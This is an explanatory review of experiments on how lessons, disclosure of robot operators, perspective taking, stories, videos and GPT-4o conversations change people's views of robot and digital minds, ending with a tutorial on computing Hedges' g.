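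Much longer teaching does not necessarily have a larger effect. DiPaola's *Impact of Education on Child-Robot Relationships* followed fourth- and fifth-grade pupils who lived with a social robot for two months. Some learned about the technology and ethics of social robots, some learned to program the robot's conversations, some did both, and some had no lessons. The lessons gave pupils a clearer idea of what the robot could do, but all the groups found it equally humanlike and reported similar emotional relationships with it. Pupils who studied robot ethics trusted their robot less, as the Dutch children trusted Nao less after hearing what it lacked.

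### Revealing that a person operates the robot

In the 2020 experiment, a research assistant secretly controlled Nao from elsewhere in the room. Researchers often use this method, known as "Wizard of Oz", because it lets a robot appear more capable than it is. Telling participants about the hidden operator is another way to challenge the impression that the robot has a mind.

In *The wizard and I* (2022), 168 children aged seven to ten met a Nao robot with either a visible or a hidden operator. Knowing about the operator lowered their ratings of the robot's autonomy and human-likeness but had no effect on how alive the robot seemed, how close the children felt to it or how much they trusted it. When the robot described itself, the children saw it as less similar to themselves, but their closeness and trust again did not change.

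Disclosure can also have the opposite effect. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, participants rated a robot as more humanlike when they believed a person was controlling it remotely than when they believed it was autonomous. The researchers suggest that participants were judging the operator, whom they may have seen as a friendly and caring person communicating through a machine. Ratings of whether "the robot" is caring can't separate judgements of the machine from judgements of its operator, so studies of remote control should ask about each separately.

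### Explaining how language models work

A lesson might describe how a language model produces text in the hope that people will attribute less mind to it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, with 470 US adults who had no specialised knowledge of AI or computer science. They randomly assigned participants to one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or to no video.

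One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described suitable tasks. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. The videos shared an introduction, a conclusion, a narrator and a short account of how models learn from data. Participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

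The companion video raised these ratings compared with watching no video, but neither the machine video nor the tool video changed them. A second study with 604 people, nine months later, produced the same pattern. In that study, the machine video did make people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

With about 117 people per group, the first study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 standard deviations or more, so explaining the mechanism may have lowered mind attribution by an amount too small to detect. But the result also fits van Straten and colleagues' account of the earlier lessons for children. Knowing how a machine works doesn't settle whether it has a mind, and a physicalist would say the same about a brain. The companion video made claims about agency and intentions, which the survey asked about.

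Humanlike wording may have less influence than such explicit claims. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". These and similar differences, spread over seven or eight pages of text, did not substantially change participants' views on matters such as responsibility for harm and job losses. A separate packet of articles about catastrophic risks did change views, so the questions could detect an effect. The researchers did not ask whether AI can feel or deserves moral consideration, and the wording might have influenced those answers more.

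In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played a language model's training and afterwards scored higher on AI literacy than a control group of 133 (55.22 against 51.44). Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, only 0.06 points more than the control group's, which fell from 4.91 to 4.54. Trust may have fallen in both groups because both sets of materials discussed AI's limitations.

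## Stories, videos and instructions to take the machine's perspective

Stories, videos and perspective-taking exercises are mostly meant to change how people feel about machines, whereas lectures and factual descriptions are meant to change what people believe about them. *Perspective taking* means deliberately imagining another being's thoughts and feelings. Psychologists have proposed two main ways it could increase moral concern. On one account, imagining how someone feels produces *empathic concern*, emotions such as compassion and warmth that make people care more about that person's welfare. If the person clearly belongs to a group, the concern spreads to the whole group. On the other account, the exercise increases *self-other overlap*, or felt closeness, because the other person seems more like oneself.

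Experiments have found that perspective taking can improve people's attitudes toward other races, older people and people with disabilities. Ladak and colleagues (2023) tested whether it also improves attitudes toward a farmed pig and an artificial mind.

### A software worker in a factory

In the experiment on artificial minds, 273 US participants from Prolific read about a future in which people scan human brains and build software copies called emulations. They then read an article about one emulation whose makers put it to work in a factory. The article described the emulation's unpleasant working conditions, their psychological effects and its shutdown once it became obsolete.

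The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. Before reading the article, one group was told to imagine how the emulation felt, another was told to stay objective and detached, and the third received neither instruction. The researchers measured empathic concern by averaging ratings of six emotions, including sympathy and tenderness. They measured closeness by asking participants to choose one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees.

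| Measure | Take its perspective | No instructions | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the emulation's feelings (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.40 | 2.71 |
| Empathic concern (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Closeness (1 to 7) | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 |
| Moral concern for emulations (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |

The instructions changed what participants paid attention to but didn't significantly affect their moral concern (F = 0.10, p = .908) or their scores on the Substratism Scale (p = .575).

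The experiment can't rule out that the instructions raised moral concern slightly, by up to a quarter of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between perspective taking and no instructions runs from about −0.65 to 0.45 points.

All three groups read about the factory, so the experiment tested the instructions and not the story. The story might have raised everyone's moral concern equally.

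Participants also found the article hard to believe, rating its believability 2.51 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for the article about the pig. But the 271 people in the pig experiment showed no significant difference in moral concern for farmed pigs either (p = .219), so disbelief can't fully explain the lack of a significant difference.

### Why an indirect effect can appear without an overall effect

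Ladak and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They multiplied the effect of the instructions on empathic concern by the association between empathic concern and moral concern, and did the same for closeness. The remaining effect of the instructions on moral concern was the "direct effect".

The table compares perspective taking with staying objective. The figures are standardised regression coefficients, which in this design are about half as large as the corresponding differences between conditions, measured in standard deviations.

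| Path from perspective taking to moral concern | Effect |
|---|---|
| Through empathic concern | 0.07 |
| Through closeness | 0.05 |
| Direct effect | −0.14 |
| Overall effect | −0.03 |

Both indirect effects were statistically significant, but the direct effect cancelled them out. Ladak and colleagues suggest that staying objective may have its own benefit, because detached readers may conclude through reasoning that what a mind is made of doesn't matter morally.

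The indirect effects are weaker evidence than the overall effect because they depend partly on a correlation. Random assignment supports the claim that the instructions changed empathic concern, but not that empathic concern then changed moral concern, since people who already cared about artificial minds may have felt more compassion while reading. The indirect effect through closeness was also no longer significant after adjusting for personal distress, politics and other characteristics.

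The estimate of objectivity's apparent benefit has a similar problem, because it compares people who felt equally compassionate and close to the emulation under different instructions. Someone who feels compassion despite trying to stay detached may have been unusually sympathetic to machines from the start. The group told to stay objective would then show more moral concern at each level of compassion, even if objectivity had no effect.

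The indirect effects also don't show that encouraging perspective taking works better than giving no instructions, since neither path was significant in that comparison. Some of the difference from the objective group may exist because that group suppressed feelings it would otherwise have had. A 2020 meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues found that such suppression accounts for most of the effect of perspective taking on empathic concern for other people.

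### Writing about a day in a robot's life

In *Exploratory Investigation of the Effects of Perspective Taking and Awareness of Vulnerability* (2024), the psychologist Shinnosuke Ikeda showed 360 people a picture of the robot Nao and gave them five and a half minutes to write about a day in its life. The study was conducted online in Japanese. One group wrote from the robot's point of view. Another was told that the robot was fragile and could not be restored after severe damage. A third group received both instructions, and a control group received neither.

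| Measure | Control | Robot's view | Fragile | Both | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 3.55 | 3.45 | 3.36 | .624 |
| Anxiety about robots (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.52 | .720 |
| Familiarity with the robot (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.37 | 4.46 | 4.26 | .433 |

None of the measures differed significantly between groups. The participants' vocabulary suggests that they followed the instructions. The Japanese word for "break" was characteristic of the group that learned about fragility, and "master" and "human" were characteristic of the group that took the robot's view. But with about 90 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.42 standard deviations or more between any two groups.

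Ikeda did not measure moral concern. The robot in the instructions could talk and do simple chores, so many participants probably imagined an uneventful day that gave them little reason to feel sorry for the robot. The factory article, by contrast, described mistreatment.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Diversity Training With Robots*, Wullenkord and Eyssel (2022) had 55 people in Germany, mostly students, write about the everyday life of the robot Nao. Eighteen took the robot's perspective, 20 tried to avoid stereotypes about robots, and 17 had no further instructions. All answered questions about their attitudes before and after writing. The results seem at first to show that taking a robot's perspective does harm.

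Anxiety about robots averaged 2.71 out of 7 in the group that avoided stereotypes, 3.53 in the perspective-taking group and 3.63 in the control group. But these averages combine answers from before and after the writing task, so the group that avoided stereotypes may have been less anxious from the start. From before to after the task, anxiety rose slightly in the perspective-taking group and fell in the other two, but the difference between the groups' changes was not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

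Changes in how much participants liked robots differed significantly (p = .044). But Wullenkord and Eyssel tested seven outcomes, and with seven independent tests, at least one would fall below .05 by chance about 30% of the time. The claim in the paper's subtitle that perspective taking "backfires" is too strong for these results. There was no significant effect on mind attribution, and the questionnaire did not cover moral concern.

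### Names, backstories and feelings

*Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015) describes an experiment on whether a story changes how people treat a particular robot. The researchers asked 101 people to hit a small, insect-like toy robot with a mallet and timed how long they hesitated. Some participants first read that the robot was called Frank, was friendly and easily distracted, and liked the colour red. Others read about an unnamed "object" that had once got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read no story.

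People hesitated for an average of 5.44 seconds before hitting Frank, 6.06 seconds before hitting the unnamed object and 3.53 seconds when there was no story. A story therefore seems not to have needed a name or a friendly personality to make people hesitate longer. The evidence for each story's effect is modest, because the p-values were just under .05 in one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. Ordinary two-sided tests would have roughly doubled the p-values.

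The effect was much clearer when the robot had been motionless. Participants hesitated for an average of 6.45 seconds with a story and 2.58 without one. When the robot had been moving around, the averages were 5.05 and 4.44 seconds, and the difference was not significant. Darling and colleagues suggest that the stories may have raised expectations that the toy's simple movements didn't meet, or that some participants may have disliked insects.

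Participants who were generally more compassionate hesitated for 6.39 seconds, compared with 3.55 for the rest, which suggests that sympathy played some part, though people might also hesitate because they don't want to break something valuable. The researchers did not ask for opinions about robots in general.

Stories about a robot's feelings can also affect hypothetical life-and-death decisions. In a 2019 study by Sari Nijssen, Barbara Müller and Markus Paulus, participants decided whether to sacrifice a human, a humanlike robot or a machine-like robot to save a group of injured people. According to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a press release from Radboud University, participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot when the researchers presented it as conscious, with its own thoughts, pain and emotions. *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a press release from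 LMU Munich, where Paulus works, adds that many participants were ready to let the injured people die to spare such a robot.

Paulus concludes that participants gave the robot some moral status. But the researchers had stipulated that the robot had feelings, as with the AI assistant Corion, so the conclusion applies only to the robot in the story.

A backstory had less effect when people worked with a robot. In *Feeling with a robot*, Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023) had 180 people solve an online puzzle by following a robot's movements on video. Half read that the robot was called Charlie, liked helping people and had enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends. The other half read a technical description. Participants then rated their empathy for the robot and could sign a petition to upgrade it, write in its guestbook or move on.

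Empathy averaged 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4 with Charlie's story and 1.86 with the technical description (p = .071). Of the 90 people in each group, 57 signed or wrote something for Charlie, compared with 54 for the robot with the technical description. The results may be weak because Charlie's story did not make the robot seem significantly more humanlike in a manipulation check. Schömbs and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people donated more money for a robot with a technical description than for one with a humanlike description.

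### Videos of people hitting robots

Boston Dynamics published videos of its staff kicking and pushing robots to demonstrate the machines' balance. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, used such videos in an experiment with 160 people recruited through Prolific. Each person watched one of five videos, chosen at random and lasting between 46 seconds and 2 minutes 41 seconds. Four showed either the doglike robot Spot or the humanoid Atlas, with or without a person harming it, and the fifth showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

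Contrary to the researchers' expectations and earlier findings, harm did not make the robots seem more capable of thought and feeling. Viewers even rated Spot as less conscious when they saw a person harming it (p = .006). But the other video of Spot showed it opening a door, and Küster and colleagues suggest that this unexpectedly humanlike ability made it seem conscious. Since the videos differed in what the robots did, the study cannot isolate the effect of harm.

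Participants also rated whether the robot deserved compassion, fairness and protection from harm. These ratings were higher for Atlas when a person harmed it than when nobody did (p = .002), but harm made no significant difference for Spot. Viewers of the harmful videos rated Atlas no more conscious than Spot but thought Atlas deserved more protection. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that people can become more protective of a robot without seeing it as more conscious.

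A robot's appearance also seems to matter. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) showed 201 people videos of robots being physically mistreated. The robots varied in how human they looked, and the researchers concluded that human-likeness determines whether people extend moral consideration to a robot.

Küster and colleagues did ask about robots and AI in general, but these questions covered discomfort, hopes and fears, not moral concern.

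| Measure | After Spot | After Atlas | After Roomba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort with robots (1 to 9) | 4.64 | 4.22 | 3.13 |
| Hopes for AI (1 to 7) | 5.49 | 5.31 | 4.85 |

People who watched the more advanced robots, Spot and Atlas, were more uncomfortable with robots and more hopeful about AI than people who watched a Roomba. Average concern about AI did not differ significantly between the groups, but the Spot and Atlas viewers worried more about job losses. Everyone watched a video, so the difference in discomfort could come from Spot and Atlas unsettling people, the Roomba calming them, or both.

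### From one robot to robots in general

Sympathy for one robot would change opinion about robot rights only if it spread to other machines. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) reviews evidence on this transfer. Several studies found that meeting one robot improved attitudes towards robots in general, and in a 2014 study, imagining a friendly encounter had the same effect. But another study found that contact made people who already disliked robots more negative about all of them. Most of this research concerns attitudes and intentions, so it gives little indication of whether people would act differently.

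A video may also be a weak substitute for contact. In *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott (2021) had some participants meet a robot and others watch a video by a friend who had met it. Meeting the robot affected both self-reported attitudes and implicit attitudes, which opinion surveys don't measure and researchers assess indirectly, for example through reaction times. The friend's video affected only implicit attitudes.

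None of these story and video experiments tested whether sympathy for one robot raises moral concern for robots in general. A researcher could test this by giving some people a story about a robot and others an unrelated text, then asking about that robot and about robots in general. Ladak and colleagues note that people who rate several groups in a row may base later answers on earlier ones. They recommend randomly assigning each participant to only one of the questions. This would require a larger sample, but participants could not adjust their answer about robots in general to seem consistent with their answer about the robot in the story.

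## Conversations in which a language model argues for digital minds

A language model can reply to each person's objections, whereas a lecture gives every listener the same arguments. In *Increasing Concern for Digital Beings Through LLM Persuasion* (2024), Carter Allen and the moral psychologist Lucius Caviola tested whether a short conversation with a language model could make people care more about digital beings.

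### Four rounds with GPT-4o

The researchers recruited a sample of 400 US participants through Prolific that matched the national population in age, gender and political views, and analysed answers from 397. Participants read about "digital humans", described as future computer simulations of entire people, including their bodies and brains, that would be able to feel suffering and pleasure exactly as biological humans do.

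Participants then compared digital humans with typical humans on three sliders from 0 to 100. They rated how intelligent digital humans would be, how capable of suffering they would be, and how bad it would be to harm one. A harm rating of 100 meant that harming a digital human would be as bad as harming a typical human. Participants rated chimpanzees the same way.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to discuss either chimpanzees or digital humans. Participants first explained their harm rating in writing, then exchanged four rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue that harming the being was as bad as harming a typical human. Afterwards, participants saw their original ratings and could change any that no longer matched their views. This procedure may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

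The table shows each group's ratings of the being it discussed. The last column gives the change as a share of the distance between the first average and 100.

| Rating | Before | After | Change | Reported effect (d) | Share of distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees: badness of harm | 83.9 | 87.6 | 3.7 | 0.36 | 23% |
| Chimpanzees: capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 2.7 | 0.21 | 21% |
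| Chimpanzees: intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 7.3 | 0.37 | 17% |
| Digital humans: badness of harm | 44.4 | 56.9 | 12.5 | 0.59 | 22% |
| Digital humans: capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | 10.0 | 0.48 | 22% |
| Digital humans: intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 | 3.7 | 0.30 | 16% |

All six changes were statistically significant. The effect of 0.59 would be about 0.33 with the spread of participants' ratings as the divisor.

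Harm ratings rose more than three times as much for digital humans as for chimpanzees. The researchers mention that the chimpanzee ratings may have had less room to rise, and the last column supports this explanation. In both groups, ratings of harm and of the capacity to suffer moved a little over a fifth of the way from their starting point to 100. These figures are not evidence that people hold their views about digital humans less firmly than their views about animals.

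### How each group served as the other's comparison

Every participant had a conversation in which GPT-4o argued for greater concern for either digital humans or chimpanzees. Participants rated their concern for both before and after the conversation. For each being, the reported effect size compares the change in ratings among participants who discussed it with the change among those who discussed the other. The researchers did not publish averages for the being that a group had not discussed, so the 12.5-point rise may include some change that would have happened anyway.

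This design controls for influences that both groups shared, such as chatting with a polite AI and getting a second chance to answer. It may also underestimate the effect. Someone persuaded that a chimpanzee's species doesn't matter may decide that a digital human's hardware doesn't matter either, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

A conversation about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would make a cleaner comparison. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) omits a comparison group without persuasion because earlier experiments found essentially no change in belief among people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. But those experiments measured belief in conspiracy theories, which may be more stable than answers about an imaginary being that participants first encountered minutes earlier.

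In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers also randomly assigned the model to argue for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. The digital-minds study had no similar test, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o could lower concern as easily as it raised it.

The researchers planned to question the same participants again about a month later, but do not appear to have published any results from this follow-up as of December 2026.

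### Doubt about sentience or bias against digital beings

The researchers think that people care little about digital humans mainly because they doubt that digital humans could be sentient. The alternative explanation is "pure substratism", a bias against beings merely because they are digital. If doubt is the main cause, concern might grow as evidence of digital sentience accumulates.

Participants had just read that digital humans would suffer exactly as people do, but many doubted it, and the average rating of that capacity was 53.7 out of 100. Participants also disagreed strongly with each other. The standard deviation was 36.5, compared with about 29 for answers spread evenly from 0 to 100, so many participants must have chosen ratings near the ends of the scale, some mostly accepting the premise and others mostly rejecting it. Most of the messages participants sent to GPT-4o were also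 about the capacity to suffer.

Each additional point on the suffering rating also predicted 0.65 more points on the harm rating, compared with 0.12 for each point on intelligence. Before the conversations, the average harm rating was 39.5 points lower for digital humans than for chimpanzees. Given these slopes, differences in average suffering and intelligence ratings account for about 20 of those points. Bias could explain some of the rest, but slider ratings are noisy, and noise in the suffering ratings would make doubt about suffering look less important than it is.

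Causation could also run the other way, as it may have in De Freitas and colleagues' study of robots in mines. Participants who cared little about digital humans could have justified this by denying that digital humans suffer.

Doubt and bias are also hard to separate in this case, because the digital humans worked exactly like biological humans and differed only in what they were made of. A participant who denied that the digital humans could suffer was treating that difference as decisive. This may reflect a considered view about consciousness, such as the belief that it requires living cells, or a prejudice expressed as a factual belief.

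*Substratism* (Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of moral bias against AI, measured with an eight-item scale developed in five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants. People with higher scores were more likely to favour humans and animals over AIs in moral dilemmas and charity donations. The scores had little or no correlation with other prejudices.

One of their results is hard to explain by doubt about digital suffering alone. According to the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's summary in *Substratism, Societal Collapse, & The Origin of Continents*, participants favoured protecting one biological human over about 1,000 exact digital copies with the same capacity for pain. Someone who gave the copies a 50% chance of being able to suffer would expect two copies to suffer as much as one human. They would have to put the chance below one in a thousand to prefer one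 human to 1,000 copies for this reason alone. Participants also favoured one biological pig over 1,000 digital pigs, so loyalty to one's own species can't be the whole explanation. But people often reason poorly about large numbers, and some may refuse to trade a human life for any number of copies.

The data from the GPT-4o study could test this more directly. An analyst could look at the harm ratings of participants who rated digital humans' capacity to suffer near 100. If their harm ratings were also near 100, doubt about that capacity would explain most of the low concern in the full sample. If their harm ratings were much lower, something else must also contribute to the low concern.

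### Two mediation figures that look swapped

The researchers also estimated that changes in perceived suffering accounted for 5.92 points of the change in harm ratings for chimpanzees (95% confidence interval 3.40 to 8.50) and 0.60 points for digital humans (0.04 to 1.25).

These figures appear to be swapped. The indirect effect reported for chimpanzees is larger than the total rise in their harm ratings, which was only 3.7 points, and nothing in the published results suggests an opposing direct effect that would explain this. As a rough check, multiplying each rise in perceived suffering by the slope of 0.65 gives 1.8 points for chimpanzees and 6.5 for digital humans, which is much closer to the reported figures if they are swapped.

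The order of the figures affects the researchers' conclusion. If the figures are correct as published, perceived suffering would account for about 5% of the rise in concern for digital humans, and most of the persuasion would have worked in some other way. If they were swapped, it would account for nearly half. The researchers have made their data and analysis code public, so rerunning the analysis should show which order is correct.

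### Persuasion on other moral and political issues

The researchers call beliefs about digital humans "highly malleable", but experiments on political persuasion suggest that a shift of 12.5 points is fairly ordinary. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had language models argue for positions on 707 British political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*). Two versions of GPT-4o shifted agreement by 8.6 and 11.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. Among participants who had disagreed at first, the average shift across all the models and instructions was 15.2 points. The shift for digital humans is close to these figures, even without subtracting any change in the comparison group.

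The result also depends on what people are asked. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 US adults to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o for about six exchanges or to have no conversation. They instructed the model to appeal to each person's moral values. The table gives their estimates, adjusted for dropout and initial differences.

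| Outcome | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (0 to 100) | 3.9 points | 1.7 points (n.s.) |
| Agreement with transgender rights | 0.09 standard deviations | 0.09 (n.s.) |
| Willingness to act in support | 0.23 standard deviations | 0.04 (n.s.) |

People's agreement with rights changed much less than their willingness to sign a petition or take other supportive action. A language model that made people more concerned about digital humans might likewise have little effect on their support for legal rights.

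Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects faded substantially within a week. The effect on willingness to act clearly did, but the estimated effect on agreement with rights hardly changed. That estimate lost statistical significance because only 1,155 people completed the second survey. In the first survey, 12.2% of those assigned to the conversation dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the others. Under worst-case assumptions about these dropouts, only the immediate effect on willingness to act was still clearly positive.

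Other studies have found longer-lasting effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the effect had faded after two weeks. In that study, 53 participants in Hong Kong rated from 1 to 9 how immoral they found acts such as promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after arguments for leniency and rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after arguments for strictness.

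But regression to the mean would move ratings in the same directions. The neutral conversations only partly check for this, since they covered scenarios with both high and low first ratings, which could move in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. Choosing the chatbot's position at random for every scenario would have avoided the problem.

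Allen and Caviola suggest that conversations over several weeks could change views of digital humans much more. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* gives some reason to doubt this. In that study, 770 people each had four conversations with a language model about topics such as climate change, and their convictions remained fairly stable.

### What a conversation adds to a fixed text

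The GPT-4o study of digital humans can't show whether the conversational format added to the effect of the arguments, because no group read the same arguments in a fixed text. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with fixed messages on political issues. A 200-word message by GPT-4o changed opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model changed them by 2.9 points more, a 48% increase. (The article reports 41%, which doesn't match its own figures.) With the larger model GPT-4.5, a message changed opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation changed them by 3.6 points more.

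In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues report two experiments with 3,681 US participants, on immigration and school education. A single generic message from GPT-4 worked about as well as a six-turn conversation, and a message tailored to the person's background and beliefs did no better. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also reports no significant difference between single messages and conversations, but it had only eight results for messages and four for conversations.

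These findings conflict less than they seem to. The effects in Argyle and colleagues' experiments were only about 2.5 to 4 points. A 48% increase from conversation would add between 1.2 and 1.9 points, and the researchers say they could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5.

Other fixed material can be as persuasive as a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with standard campaign methods. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, chatbots in their first experiment were about as persuasive as videos of humans, immediately and five weeks later.

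Where conversations do have an advantage, it may be because they contain more material. Those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words. Models also persuaded people more when they made more factual claims, with each additional claim adding about 0.3 points. At that rate, it would take about ten additional claims to explain GPT-4o's 2.9-point advantage, but conversations across the experiments averaged only 5.6 in total, so more facts probably explain only part of the difference.

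People may also be more persuaded when someone answers their own objections. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, tailoring arguments to a person's initial views and background added only about 0.4 points, but that is different from answering an objection as it comes up. In the digital-minds study, participants gave GPT-4o an average of 5.9 out of 7 for understanding their views and 4.4 for making points they hadn't considered. Those who felt better understood raised their harm ratings more. The model may have persuaded them because it understood them, or they may have felt understood because they had come to agree with it.

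A researcher could separate these explanations by giving some participants the transcript of another person's conversation to read. Both groups would see the same arguments at the same length, but only the participants who talked with the model could raise objections.

Conversations also give the researcher less control over what participants learn. When instructed to focus on facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model arguing for digital minds might present a disputed theory of consciousness as established science. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of accurate information on people's views would have to check the transcripts. The researcher should also correct any errors with participants afterwards, as the researchers in the conspiracy experiments did.

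## Computing and reading Hedges' g

Participants' concern about harming digital humans rose by 12.5 points after a conversation with GPT-4o. That is an effect of 0.59 or 0.33 standard deviations, depending on which standard deviation (the *standardiser*) the researcher divides by. According to *Mean Differences*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, researchers very often don't say which one they used. The results therefore have to be converted to the same units before the chatbot can be compared with the cards about legal personhood or the lectures about robot minds.

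### Two separate groups

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, uses an invented example in which ten people rate one film and ten others rate another, from 1 to 10. The averages are 8.7 and 7.7, and the standard deviations are 0.82 and 0.95. The calculation of g has four steps:

1. Subtract the averages: 8.7 − 7.7 = 1.0.
2. Pool the two standard deviations, giving larger groups more weight: √{[(n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}. With ten people in each group, this is √[(9 × 0.82² + 9 × 0.95²) / 18] = 0.89.
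3. Divide the difference by the pooled standard deviation to get Cohen's d, which is 1.13.
4. Multiply d by the correction J = 1 − 3/(4df − 1), where df, the degrees of freedom, is n₁ + n₂ − 2. Here df is 18, J is 1 − 3/71 = 0.958, and g is 1.08.

Hedges (1981) introduced the correction in *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, which proves that d is too large on average in small samples. This happens because researchers estimate the standard deviation from the same few people, and underestimating it raises d by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers d. Averaging many small studies doesn't remove the bias, because they all share it. With only four degrees of freedom, d overstates the true effect by about 25%.

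| People per group | df | J |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.903 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.958 |
| 20 | 38 | 0.980 |
| 40 | 78 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 198 | 0.996 |
| 300 | 598 | 0.999 |

The formula for J is an approximation, but Hedges found that its error is at most 0.007, and far smaller with ten or more degrees of freedom. Most experiments on robot rights and machine minds have hundreds of participants, so g and d are nearly equal. The small-sample correction is therefore almost never the reason two such studies report different effect sizes.

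A 95% confidence interval for two separate groups is g ± 1.96 × SE, where the standard error (SE) is approximately

SE = √[(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + g²/(2(n₁ + n₂))]

For the films, the standard error is 0.48 and the interval runs from 0.14 to 2.02. People probably prefer the first film, but the preference could be slight or very large.

### Turning a t-value into an effect size

Many articles give averages and t-values (test statistics for a difference between two averages) but no standard deviations. For separate groups, a reader can still compute d:

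d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

When the groups are the same size, this simplifies to 2t/√N, where N is the total number of participants. De Freitas and colleagues reported t-values for the two lectures about robot minds, but not the standard deviations or the exact group sizes. The table uses an assumed group size of 100 people per lecture and omits the signs of the t-values, which depend only on the order of subtraction.

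| Measure (0 to 10) | Difference in points | t | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that robots could have conscious minds | 3.34 | 8.90 | 1.26 | 0.96 to 1.56 |
| Interest in the robot as a companion | 1.63 | 4.31 | 0.61 | 0.33 to 0.89 |
| Comfort in a restaurant with robot staff | 1.48 | 3.63 | 0.51 | 0.23 to 0.80 |
| Comfort in a shop with robot staff | 1.23 | 3.18 | 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
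| Robot blurs the line between humans and machines | 0.98 | 2.44 | 0.35 | 0.07 to 0.62 |

The assumption of equal groups matters little. With 80 people in one group and 120 in the other, the effect on belief would be 1.28 instead of 1.26. De Freitas and colleagues published both t (4.88, with 201 participants) and d (0.69) for another experiment in the same article, so the method can be checked against it. The formula also gives 0.69.

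The lectures' effects on comfort and companionship were between a third and a half as large as their effect on belief. All five intervals are wide. For example, the effect on comfort in a shop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73, so a follow-up study planned around the estimate of 0.45 might have far too few participants.

### Measuring the same people twice

When the same people answer before and after reading something, the numerator is their average change. There are three common choices of standardiser:

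- the standard deviation of the first answers
- the average of the standard deviations of the first and second answers
- the standard deviation of the changes, which gives an effect size known as d_z

The first two usually give similar results, because a few minutes of reading rarely changes the spread of answers much. If the material might change it, the standard deviation of the first answers is safer, since the material can't have affected them.

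The standard deviation of the changes can be very different. It depends on r, the correlation between first and second answers:

SD of changes = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2r × SD₁ × SD₂)

If the answers are equally spread out both times, the standard deviation of the changes simplifies to SD × √(2(1 − r)). When people keep roughly the same positions relative to one another, r is high and this standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives a large effect. The table shows the d_z equivalent of an effect of 0.30 measured against the spread of people's answers.

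| r | SD of changes, as a multiple of the SD of answers | d_z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

*Mean Differences* gives a more extreme example with fixed means and standard deviations. As r rises from 0.05 to 0.95, d_z increases from 0.31 to 1.24, while the effect size based on the average standard deviation stays at 0.43.

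Dividing the average change by the spread of answers shows how far the group moved relative to how much its members already disagreed, while dividing it by the spread of individual changes, which gives d_z, shows how consistently people moved. If nearly everyone became one point friendlier to robots on a 100-point scale, d_z could be very large even though the material had barely changed anyone's opinion.

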